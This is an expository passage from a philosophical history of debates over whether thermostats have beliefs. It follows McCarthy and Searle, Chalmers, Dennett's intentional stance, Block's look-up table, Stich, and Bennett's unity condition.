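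Searle conflated the two issues in a BBC radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984). He recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold, and just right. In his paper, however, McCarthy ascribed only one of these beliefs to a thermostat at a time. Searle said that he admired McCarthy's courage and promised a simple and decisive refutation of this claim and several others by AI researchers.

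Searle argued that no program is enough, by itself, to give a system a mind. Programs consist entirely of formal rules for handling symbols, and such rules aren't sufficient for the contents that minds have, since thoughts are about things. McCarthy could accept this argument and still say that a thermostat has beliefs, because he ascribed them on the basis of how its states connect with the room and the furnace. Searle also remarked that anything can count as running a program, even the pen on his desk, whose program is "Stay there," but describing a thermostat as a computer doesn't remove its connections with the room.

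Searle had an answer to people who appeal to a system's connections with the world. He argued that if the man in the Chinese room sat inside a robot and some of his symbols came from a camera, he still wouldn't know what they meant. We can build the same case for the thermostat. A man in a box could receive one card when the air falls below 19 °C and another when it rises above 21 °C, and pull a lever according to the card, without believing anything about the temperature of the room.

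In a draft of his commentary for the same issue of the journal, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) compared the man in the Chinese room to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. By the same reasoning, the man in the box could be ignorant of the temperature while the thermostat he operates believes that the room is too cold. Searle found this sort of answer incredible, but the man's ignorance rules out the belief only if nothing except the man could have it.

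### Starting from what we already know

Searle's assertion that thermostats have no beliefs is more reasonable than it sounds, because we test theories against cases that we are surer of than any theory. We would be right to reject a theory on which no human being had ever believed anything. But Searle started from two facts, that humans have beliefs and that thermostats don't, and the second is less secure. McCarthy never denied the first. The second is a judgement about a case far from the typical ones, and people sometimes revise such judgements. Ancient Greek mathematicians, for example, commonly denied that one was a number, because they thought of a number as a plurality of units, but nobody now rejects arithmetic for treating one as a number.

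McCarthy's commentary repeated his comparison of thermostats with the numbers 0 and 1, so he presumably thought that the concept of belief could be broadened in the same way as the concept of number. Mathematicians had much to gain from counting 1 as a number, but it is much less clear how counting thermostats as believers would help a theory of belief. Searle's judgement that thermostats are not candidates for belief should therefore carry some weight.

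Searle could also have applied another of his arguments to the thermostat. He wrote that we ascribe mental states to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of stuff similar to our own. We would treat a sufficiently humanlike robot in the same way, until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. The thermostat does badly by this standard, because a two-line switching rule accounts for its behaviour and it isn't made of stuff similar to our own.

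McCarthy had already granted that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat, and Searle largely agreed. But Searle thought that ascribing a belief is unwarranted when we don't need to, while McCarthy thought it could still be legitimate. Searle's rule is sensible but has to be applied carefully, because if neuroscientists one day explained every movement of a dog cell by cell, few of us would conclude that the dog had never believed it was going for a walk.

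### "In exactly the same sense"

According to Searle, we are asked to accept that the thermostat has beliefs "in exactly the same sense" as we and our families do. In the sentence Searle quoted, however, McCarthy wrote only that such machines "can be said to have beliefs". Elsewhere in the article, Searle noted that two other AI pioneers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had written that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do. He seems to have attributed the same strong view to McCarthy.

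Searle had some excuse for thinking that McCarthy used "belief" in the same sense for machines and people. In his 1979 paper, McCarthy called it legitimate to ascribe a mental quality to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. But he also wrote that machines had only little minds, and that we should ascribe mental qualities to them one at a time.

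In *Themes from John Searle*, McCarthy (1987) made what looks like a concession. He said that because Searle had objected so vigorously, he would speak of "weak" mental qualities, meaning properties of a thing's internal state that correlate with its behaviour in some of the ways that a person's genuine mental qualities correlate with theirs. A thing could have a few weak beliefs and goals and not much else. The standard thermostat clearly has a weak belief in this sense, because its closed switch correlates with calling for heat, much as Anna's belief that the room is cold correlates with turning up the dial.

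Searle could have accepted all of this. If the thermostat has only weak beliefs, McCarthy's theory no longer conflicts with the fact Searle started from, and the dispute is over. But McCarthy ended his note by saying that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities wasn't clear to him.

McCarthy gave something like a reason in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), a draft reply to a piece Searle had written for the magazine. He thought that if essentially one ascription of beliefs and goals accounts for a system's behaviour, it is optional whether we say that the system "really has" them. He added that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to one another.

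Searle had dealt with this kind of point in 1980. The problem, he wrote, is what I am attributing to other people when I say that they have mental states, not how I know that they have them. This is a good reply for pain. I may have only behaviour to go on when I judge that my neighbour has a headache, but the headache is more than the behaviour. This is less obvious for belief. A dispositionalist thinks that having a belief is just being disposed to do, say and feel certain things.

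### Telephones, light switches and a candle

Searle also took McCarthy to mean that most of the other machines in the room, including the tape recorder and the light switch, have beliefs. But McCarthy's sentence was about "most machines capable of problem solving performance", and a light switch doesn't solve problems. In his commentary, McCarthy called Searle's dismissal a misunderstanding, since he wasn't proposing that all machines have beliefs. He thought ascribing beliefs was useful only when it was the best way to express what somebody knew about a system and the beliefs satisfied axioms like those in his 1979 paper. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions.

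His example was telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. If the room is at 18 °C and the furnace is on, the candle warms a standard thermostat's strip past 21 °C, the contact opens, and the room gets colder. A child who has never heard of a bimetallic strip can predict this, because children know about fooling people. Nobody needs this kind of explanation for a light switch, because knowing that "up is on" is enough to predict what it will do.

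McCarthy's criteria probably do not exclude the light switch on their own, though. We could say that it believes "Somebody wants light" when it is up and "Nobody wants light" when it is down, and that its goal is to give people what they want. These beliefs are consistent, they change when a finger moves the switch, and together with the goal they make its behaviour rational. The further requirement that the ascription be the best way to express someone's knowledge does exclude them. Calculators, which McCarthy named along with telephones and light switches, are harder to exclude. A clerk whose total comes out wrong may well say "it thinks I pressed 7 twice", which explains the mistake without referring to any electronics.

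The demand also makes the answer depend on who is asking. The thermostat is a suitable system for the child with the candle but not for a heating engineer. This is not a problem if McCarthy is only telling us when to talk about beliefs. If he is telling us which things have them, Searle's objection is a good one. Searle insisted that the difference between mental and non-mental things must lie in the things themselves, because otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds.

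### Nervous beliefs and blind faiths

Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs. Real beliefs, he said, have direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction (what must be the case for the belief to be true). They can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious, and they can be blind faiths or "hesitant cogitations". He concluded that the thermostat "is not a candidate".

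This list mixes features that any belief must have with features that only some beliefs have. A state that has no content, or that nothing would make true, isn't a belief. It is hard to show that the thermostat meets these requirements. Its direction of fit is unclear, because the closed switch could be either a report or a command. Its conditions of satisfaction are also unclear, because when the candle heats the strip, the open switch is wrong only if it is about the room rather than the strip. McCarthy makes it about the room only by choosing the sentence "The room is too hot" to describe it.

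Searle accepted that dogs have intentional states. A dog can perhaps be nervous about whether its owner is coming home, but it would be odd to demand that it be capable of superstition or blind faith. We also wouldn't deny that a Martian had beliefs just because it never felt anxious about any of them. If Searle meant that a believer must be capable of everything on his list, he was describing human belief. He probably didn't mean that, since he ended the list with "any kind of beliefs", which suggests that one kind would be enough.

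Strength and dogmatism fall somewhere in between. We call a person dogmatic when he holds on to a belief despite having evidence against it. A thermostat whose contact was welded shut would go on calling for heat at 30 °C, but that wouldn't be dogmatism, because a thermostat never weighs evidence. Its switch is either open or closed, so it has no state that corresponds to a weak suspicion that the room is chilly. Searle's list therefore points to the fact that beliefs usually respond to evidence and to one another, which isn't peculiar to human beings. His argument would have been better if he had said so and left out nervous beliefs.

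### Whether mind would be everywhere

Searle thought that McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs would be fatal to strong AI even if it were true. He argued that we wanted to know what distinguishes the mind from thermostats and livers, and that strong AI could not explain this if thermostats have minds too, because then "the mind is everywhere".

Even if thermostats have beliefs, it doesn't follow that beliefs are everywhere. Most things don't control anything, and McCarthy denied beliefs to stones. But the example of the marble in the bowl showed that McCarthy's criteria are looser than he thought, so Searle's worry has some basis.

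Even if belief were very common, a science could study it. Every object has a temperature, and physicists still study heat. Psychologists could go on asking why people can plan a holiday and thermostats can't, and they would answer in terms of memory, inference and language instead of belief. Searle would be right that belief no longer distinguished things that have minds from things that don't. Defenders of strong AI would then need another way to make that distinction, but he gave no reason to think that they couldn't find one.

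Searle's worry about the eye of the beholder is harder to answer. He had written in *Scientific American* that the man in the Chinese room could just as well interpret his symbols as chess moves, and a spectator could take them for stock-market predictions, because symbols have no meaning of their own. McCarthy replied in the 1989 letter that cryptographers know this is wrong. If someone decides that the character for "dog" means IBM, it must mean IBM every time it appears, and the other characters in each sentence must fit that reading, which soon becomes impossible. In English, a simple substitution cipher longer than about 20 letters generally has only one solution. One can always invent a language in which a long Chinese conversation is a stock-market prediction, but the rules of that language will be about as long as the conversation.

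McCarthy thought that the same holds for beliefs. Once someone has found an ascription that accounts for what a robot does, finding a substantially different one that works as well is about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. This is a good answer to Searle for systems that do a great deal. But McCarthy required the behaviour to be substantial in amount and variety, and the thermostat's is not. On the cold day described earlier, the standard thermostat switches the furnace on and off about fifteen times in 24 hours. If that pattern were a coded message, it could be about alternating turns in a chess game ("White to move, Black to move") as easily as about heat.

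The thermostat's switch is connected to the air and the furnace but not to a chessboard, so we can rule out beliefs about chess. But these connections don't decide between the rival sets of beliefs described earlier. McCarthy's reply therefore defends the beliefs of a Chinese-speaking robot against Searle's charge but does little to defend those of a thermostat.

### Lending our purposes to our tools

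Searle thought we speak as McCarthy does because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to extend our own intentionality to them. We say that an automatic door knows when to open and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he thought these were metaphors and proved nothing.

Searle put this more precisely in his response to the commentators. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he distinguished intrinsic intentionality (called original intentionality in earlier sections) from intentionality that exists only relative to an observer. Observer-relative ascriptions always depend on the observers' intrinsic intentionality. On this view, it is fine to tell a child that the candle fools the thermostat, but only the child and the speaker have minds.

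This may explain why we talk about thermostats as we do, but explaining why we say something doesn't show that it is false. The explanation is also incomplete, because a car extends its owner's purposes at least as much as a thermostat does, yet McCarthy had found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars.

There is also a question about what the owner lends the thermostat. Suppose the room drops to 18.9 °C at three in the morning and the thermostat turns on the heat. The owner is asleep and doesn't know the temperature. Her choice of 20 °C makes 18.9 count as too cold, but the information that the room is now at 18.9 came from the air through the metal strip. Searle can reply that the strip is only bent metal and isn't about anything until somebody interprets it. To assess this reply, we need to know whether a state can get its content from its causes or history without an interpreter. Later philosophers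 tried to show how learning or natural selection could provide that content.

### What it might be like to be a thermostat

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that Searle identifies intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality. If he is right, whether a thermostat could have real beliefs depends partly on whether it could be conscious. Most people in the dispute had assumed it couldn't, but the philosopher David Chalmers did not, and in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he asked what it might be like to be a thermostat.

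Chalmers began with the idea of an information state, adapted from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. An information state is one of a set of alternatives, and a physical thing realizes such states when differences in its condition affect what happens next. The strip in a thermostat can be in countless positions, but the furnace responds only to whether the contact is open or closed. Chalmers noticed that the structure of our experience seems to match the structure of the information our brains process. He therefore speculated that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential.

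If all information is accompanied by experience, so is the information in a thermostat. The thermostat Chalmers described could heat, cool or do nothing, so it had three information states and might have three very simple experiences, which he compared to black, white and grey. A standard thermostat, which only turns the heat on and off, might have two. To make this seem less absurd, he imagined going down the scale from people to dogs, mice and slugs. The processing gets simpler at each step, but it is hard to find a step at which experience would suddenly disappear. He argued that anyone who thinks it crazy to continue down to the thermostat needs to explain what it lacks that experience obviously requires.

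That challenge doesn't show that thermostats feel anything. A property can be necessary for experience without being obviously necessary, and Chalmers allowed that perhaps only some kinds of information have an experiential side. Searle would also have objected to the starting point. In 1980 he had said that thermostats process information only in the sense that rainstorms do, because an outsider can describe them that way. Chalmers's definition largely avoids this objection, since a switch's position affects a furnace whether or not anyone observes it. But it does so by leaving out meaning. It defines information by the number of alternative states and their effects, so a state can carry information without being about anything.

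For this reason, Chalmers could be right about experience without the thermostat believing anything. Suppose that the standard thermostat has a faint experience of white while its switch is closed and of black while it is open. Neither experience is true or false. Nothing about the white makes it represent that the room is too cold, rather than that the strip is cold or that the furnace should be on. Searle noted that some human mental states, such as undirected anxiety and depression, aren't about anything, and the thermostat's experience of white could also be about nothing. To believe that the room was too cold, the thermostat would still need a state with that content, and McCarthy and Searle had been arguing since 1980 about whether it had one.

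## Dennett on prediction as the test of belief, 1971–1993

Daniel Dennett began by asking how well we can predict a thing's behavior by supposing that it has beliefs, whereas Searle asked whether anything inside a thermostat is really about the room. Dennett came to hold that if the supposition works well enough, the thing has beliefs, and we can work out afterwards which of its inner states represent what. He developed this idea using the examples of a chess computer and a thermostat. Researchers have since built numerical tests on it, and philosophers have applied it to chatbots.

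### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, we predict its moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed and predict its moves from its program. From the intentional stance, we ask what a rational player with the machine's information and goals would do. The best chess computers of the day were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did best to treat the machine rather like a human player.

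We can predict what the standard thermostat will do from all three stances. From the physical stance, we calculate how far the metal strip will bend toward the contact as the room cools. This is laborious, but we could not predict from the other two stances that a corroded contact will leave the house cold. From the design stance, we read on the box that the thermostat turns the heat on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. From the intentional stance, we say that it wants the room to be at 20 °C and will turn on the heat when it believes the room is too cold.

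Suppose a visitor has seen only the thermostat's dial and bets, in each minute of the 93-minute cycle traced earlier, on whether the furnace is on. He assumes the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, so he bets "on" whenever the room is below 20 °C and "off" whenever it is above. He wins for 45 minutes and loses for 48. He would do better to ignore what the thermostat wants and always bet "off", which wins for 64.

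He could predict every switch correctly by ascribing a looser desire, for a room between 19 and 21 °C, and assuming that the thermostat does not turn the heating on or off while that desire is satisfied. But he would have to learn the two limits from the design or by watching the device, and his predictions would be the same as those printed on its box.

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it. He did not claim that such a system really has beliefs, and our predictions would be the same if we called them "belief-analogues" instead. Searle could have accepted nearly all of this, since he had no objection to useful metaphors.

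Dennett also considered whether the intentional stance forces human categories on things that aren't human. He imagined the inhabitants of a distant planet. However unlike us they are, if natural selection has shaped them, we can work out what benefits and threatens them and what they would need to know, and use this to predict their behaviour. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because the only ideas we bring from our own case are those of rationality, perception and action. We needn't suppose that they share our pleasures or outlook, or even that they eat and sleep.

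### Reliable and voluminous prediction

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one. Its beliefs are those it has under the most predictive interpretation.

The interpreter must ascribe belief in the truths that bear on the thing's interests and that its experience has put within its reach. She then ascribes the desires it ought to have, which for a person include survival and comfort, and predicts that it will do what is reasonable given those beliefs and desires. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

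Dennett thought this strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals, and even on clams, since a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. He thought it also works a little on lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path, and used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump.

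Dennett didn't say how many predictions count as voluminous. The standard thermostat is highly reliable, and on a cold day we can predict about thirty switchings, but each one just turns the heat on or off. If it believes the room is cold, we can predict only that it will turn on the heat, whereas we can predict that a man who believes his house is cold will put on a sweater, complain, look for the draught or go to the pub.

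### The lectern and the Martians

If the strategy only has to work a little, it seems to work on everything. Dennett tried it on the lectern in the room where he was speaking, supposing that the lectern believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional strategy doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up beliefs and desires to fit. But for people, animals and computers, the intentional strategy is often the only practical one.

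This reason also counts against the thermostat, at least when an engineer is predicting its behavior, because she knows what it will do before she ascribes any beliefs to it. A child may not know this, but Dennett thought it would be intolerable if a thing were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He insisted that although we are free to adopt the stance or not, how well it would work is an objective fact.

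The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested an example that presses this problem, in which Martians are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and calculate days ahead what ink marks will record the closing prices, without needing to suppose that anybody believes anything. If others are believers because we need the intentional stance to predict them, then we don't seem to be believers from the Martians' point of view.

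Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other motions, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had nearly the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern in the world. Dennett compared them to someone who doesn't realize that different devices can serve as the spark plug in an engine.

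He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She asks her husband whether he is bringing the boss to dinner and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the road, and he can't understand how the human managed it with so little information. A member of Dennett's audience objected that the Martian could have calculated the human's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from events on the road had produced a true statement about them.

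Dennett pointed out a flaw in his own story, since a Martian who bets against a human is already treating her as a believer. He took this to show that beings who communicate and predict can't avoid adopting the intentional stance toward themselves and each other. That is plausible, but the argument about the stockbroker doesn't depend on it.

The stockbroker argument supports attributing beliefs to thermostats less well than it supports attributing them to people. Dennett said that the patterns the Martians missed by relying on physics alone could be described only from the intentional stance. An engineer can describe the thermostat's patterns from the design stance, without mentioning beliefs. She knows, for example, that a thermostat with an electronic sensor could replace the bimetallic one and keep the house just as warm.

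### From the thermostat to the water tank and back

Dennett nevertheless kept the thermostat as the lowest case on his scale. "Going along with the gag", he granted it about half a dozen possible beliefs. One might be that the room is too cold, another that the boiler is off, and a third that turning on the boiler will warm the room.

He immediately took most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that something, A, is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. We fill in the letters by looking at what the device happens to be connected to. If we replace the metal strip with a float and the furnace with a pump, the standard thermostat's switch, with its one bit of memory, will start filling a tank when the water falls below 19 cm and stop when it rises above 21 cm. The switch works as before, but its "belief"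 is now about water. Dennett thought such a device could equally well regulate the speed of a train.

So the original state was about this boiler only because the device is fastened to it. Dennett allowed that such a link gives the state a kind of meaning, but one that is far too easy to change.

He then improved the thermostat in stages. He gave it an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He added some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Finally, he let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping.

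This device wouldn't work if it were connected to the water tank, because shivering people give it no information about the water level and a delivery of heating oil won't raise that level. Each addition leaves fewer jobs the device could do without internal changes, and so fewer things its states could be about. Dennett said that we eventually reach a system for which only one interpretation is practically possible, though others always remain possible in principle. At that point, we say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

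The additions also help with the older problem of whether the closed switch is a report or a command. The improved thermostat might respond to the information that the room is cold by ordering fuel or inspecting the windows, or it might leave the boiler off because the fuel dealer is about to lower his price. A state that contributes to so many different actions, depending on what else is happening in the system, looks much more like a report than a command.

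Dennett concluded that there is no point between the thermostat and us at which real representation begins. Our own beliefs depend on our surroundings too. He borrowed Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that what people there call water is chemically different. If someone moved you there in an instant and you couldn't detect the difference, you would be like the simple switch that responds the same way in a room and a tank. But Twin Earth would have to be almost an exact copy of Earth for you to miss the change, whereas the switch would work the same way even in a bathtub.

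### Inner structure and Block's look-up table

Dennett's test of belief is a test of behaviour, but he thought we could also learn from it about what is inside a system. Adding ten percent more inputs or words to recognize tends to make a system's internal machinery orders of magnitude more complicated. Brains are finite, yet they go on learning new words and theories, so they must have an economical way of representing things that can be extended almost without limit. Language is the only such system we know of. Dennett therefore thought some version of Fodor's inner language would probably prove correct, but as a scientific discovery and not as part of what "belief" means. On his view, an inner state counts as a representation because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that we can already predict from the intentional stance.

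This argument does not apply to the standard thermostat. We can list everything it does in a table with six entries, one for each combination of three temperature ranges and two previous positions of the switch. A device that looked up what to do in this table would behave just like one that used a metal disc, so we can infer almost nothing about how a thermostat works inside from the fact that it is predictable.

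Also in 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In his thought experiment, programmers pick out all the conversations in which the second person's lines are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and prints the next line. When you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It will converse sensibly for an hour whatever you type, but Block said that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

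Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, but his machine is awkward for Dennett too. We could reliably predict a great many of its replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha.

Dennett's remarks about complexity suggest the reply that nobody could build the machine. Block himself assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Anything that could really talk for an hour would need a more efficient method, and perhaps any such method would be enough for belief.

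Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Anyone who amends the definition to require that an intelligent system avoid such an explosion of possibilities has conceded that what happens inside the system matters. This seems right, because when Dennett wrote that predictability is all there is to being a believer, he was saying what belief is, and a merely possible machine can refute that kind of claim. Dennett could retreat to the claim that, among things that could actually exist, the predictable ones are believers. That may be true, but it makes predictability excellent evidence of belief rather than all there is to it.

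A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends behaviourism by arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processing, shows that it is unintelligent. Block had considered one possible gap in that behaviour, that the machine couldn't discuss this week's news, but argued that a castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years could still be intelligent.

Block also didn't require intelligent beings to work as we do, so a test of inner workings doesn't have to test for resemblance to humans. If we befriended Martians and then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He ruled out one kind of processing and left the rest open, though he admitted he couldn't say exactly what "richness" his machine lacked.

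### Stich on bad arithmetic and remote-controlled puppets

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) objected that Dennett's believers are too rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives you two cents too little change, you assume that he isn't yet good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat you. We describe people's muddles all the time in terms of what they believe, and Stich argued that these descriptions would make no sense if belief were part of an ideal of perfect rationality.

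Dennett had already made some allowance for irrationality in *True Believers*. He said that we begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed, and that when someone's thinking goes badly enough wrong, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. The second claim is reasonable for self-deception but not for the boy with the lemonade, whose beliefs are clear. Dennett also held that a rigorous account of such lapses would belong to the design stance. But then the best account of what the boy believes will include how he adds in his head, as well as what it would be rational for him to do.

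This objection hardly affects the thermostat, which has too few beliefs to be muddled. Stich's other example matters more for the thermostat. Dennett had admitted that we would be shaken to learn that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled by radio. Stich asked why, on Dennett's theory, this should bother us. The puppets' behaviour is just as predictable as before, so they should count as full believers, yet neither Stich nor Dennett thought they would be.

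Dennett might say that the best interpretation ascribes the beliefs to the Martians. If a Martian learned that a bridge had collapsed, his puppet would turn back before seeing or hearing any sign of it, and we could explain this only by mentioning the Martian. But this reply fails if the Martian sends only the commands a human brain would send in the puppet's place. We would then return to Block's point that how a thing produces its behaviour can matter even when the behaviour is faultless.

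Stich himself held that a belief is an inner state that helps cause behaviour. When we say that someone believes the room is cold, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say "The room is cold". The similarity depends partly on what further conclusions the state leads to. Since the thermostat's state leads to none, we should be reluctant to say that it believes the room is cold.

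Stich called this "Protagorean parochialism", after the Greek philosopher who said that man is the measure of all things. If he is right, our practice of reporting beliefs is human-centred, and changing our attitudes would not fix that. We could not say what a creature believed if its thoughts were intricate but connected quite differently from ours. It might still have beliefs, but we would have no "that" clauses to fit them. Dennett's standard is less parochial, since a creature can be rational without reasoning as we do. But Stich doubted that we have any general idea of what a creature ought to believe. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there.

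### Real patterns

Stich also complained that Dennett treated beliefs as convenient fictions. Dennett gave his fullest answer in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Physicists have good reason to take centres of gravity seriously, even though nobody will find one by cutting an object open. He contrasted them with a point that nobody has any reason to take seriously, the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost.

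Dennett used an idea from the mathematics of randomness to say when a pattern is real. Suppose ten rows of ninety dots are printed to make alternating black and white bars, with some dots changed at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. If so many are wrong that this description is no shorter than the full list, the bars are no longer there in any useful sense. Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

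By this standard, more than one pattern can be real in the same data. Dennett imagined two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. If both get rich, both patterns are real. The same could be true of the two rival sets of beliefs for the standard thermostat. Under McCarthy's rule, the thermostat believes nothing when the two sets disagree. Dennett could say that both patterns are real and that no further fact makes one correct. He expected such ties to be negligible in practice for humans, and cited McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking in support.

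Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in their brains. Dennett replied that natural selection and learning can produce orderly behaviour without an inner copy of that order, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

Dennett illustrated the intentional stance with the game of Life, which McCarthy had also used. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from about ten trillion of Life's cells, on a screen some three kilometres across. You could predict its next move by applying Life's rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do. The second method might occasionally fail, but it takes far less work.

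The thermostat passes the compression test easily. A minute-by-minute record of whether the furnace is on takes 1,440 bits for a day, and "off for 64 minutes, on for 29, and repeat" is far shorter. But this pattern isn't one of beliefs. The lectern passes even more easily, because its position is the same in all 1,440 entries. The test shows that there is some pattern in what a thing does. To show that the pattern is one of belief and desire, we must also show that describing it in those terms captures something simpler descriptions leave out. The chess player in Life meets this condition and the lectern doesn't.

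### Bennett's unity condition

Under what the philosopher Jonathan Bennett called the unity condition, we may explain a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and desires only if doing so groups together episodes that no single mechanical description groups together. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett thought that Dennett had come close to this condition without ever making it part of his theory.

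A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We gain nothing by saying that it wants food and thinks food is near, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Another animal might find food by smell on one occasion and by sound on another, and get it by running, swimming or climbing. These occasions have only one thing in common, which is that each resembles situations in which the animal could do something to get food. Since we can't describe what they have in common without mentioning getting food, we are entitled to say that the animal is trying to get food. Bennett required only a resemblance, to allow for cases where the animal is mistaken.

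The standard thermostat fails this test. A winter night, an open window and an ice pack against the cover can all make it call for heat, but they do so by cooling the same strip until it closes the same contact. Turning up the dial doesn't help it pass, because in the spiral type this only brings the strip and the contact together another way. Dennett's improved thermostat passes, since shivering people, a spoken complaint and the news that it is in Winnipeg have in common that they suggest the room probably needs warming. Bennett and Dennett therefore disagree only about the bottom of the scale. Bennett accepted that the justification for ascribing beliefs comes in degrees, but he noted that some things can still fall below the scale.

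Bennett granted that the thermostat shows the bare skeleton of belief and desire, which is doing one thing because it will bring about another. He thought an ordinary vending machine doesn't show this, because nothing it does gets coins into it. He said explicitly that his condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artifacts. The condition also doesn't mention brains, feelings or language, so the thermostat's defenders can't easily dismiss it as a demand that the thermostat be human.

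A defender could instead argue that Bennett should have looked for unity across thermostats of different designs. One thermostat has a bimetallic strip and another an electronic sensor, and no single description of their parts covers both. McCarthy had observed that the same three beliefs and one goal fit all thermostats. Talk of beliefs therefore groups together thermostats with different parts, much as it groups together two people with different brains when we say that both think it is cold.

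But unity across devices is no substitute for unity within a single device. Dennett's spark plugs and alarm clocks both have unity across devices, even though the clocks may run on springs, batteries or sunlight, and we don't need to ascribe beliefs to either. A description from the design stance is enough to group them. Similarly, "turns the heat on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C" covers every standard thermostat, whatever its internal mechanism.

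The two kinds of unity also support different predictions. If thermostats of different makes all follow the same rule, we can predict that a replacement will do what the old one did. If one animal gets food in many ways, we can predict that it will find some way to reach a rabbit that has gone underground, even if we have never seen it dig. Bennett added that we need some reason to trust this second kind of prediction. He found one in evolution, which equips animals with many mechanisms because they all help to get food, and another in learning. He mentioned that a creator could also have equipped animals this way. Thermostats have creators, who could have built a device that warms a room in whatever way is available. But they gave the standard thermostat only one way to warm a room, so we have no reason to expect it ever to close a window, however many times it has turned on the heat.

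## Stricter tests from error, learning, inference and language, 1975–1994

Bennett judged the thermostat by the variety of its behaviour. Other philosophers at about the same time looked instead at its inner state, asking whether the state can be false, how it came to control the furnace, and what else the device can do with it. Few of them were much interested in thermostats. They wanted to distinguish believers from mere detectors and had bacteria, rats and dogs in mind, but their conditions also apply to the standard thermostat.

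### A candle under the thermostat

Suppose McCarthy's child holds the candle under the standard thermostat in a 17 °C room until the strip reaches 22 °C, so that the furnace stays off. We would naturally say that the thermostat has made a mistake about the room. But its switch is in the right position for a strip above 21 °C, so we could also say that the only mistake is ours, for expecting the strip's temperature to match the room's.

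The choice matters because a belief can be false. On the simplest theory of aboutness, a state is about whatever causes it, so a thermostat could never be wrong. Either a warm room or a nearby candle can open its contact, so the open contact would mean "the room is warm or there is a candle nearby", which is true in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement.

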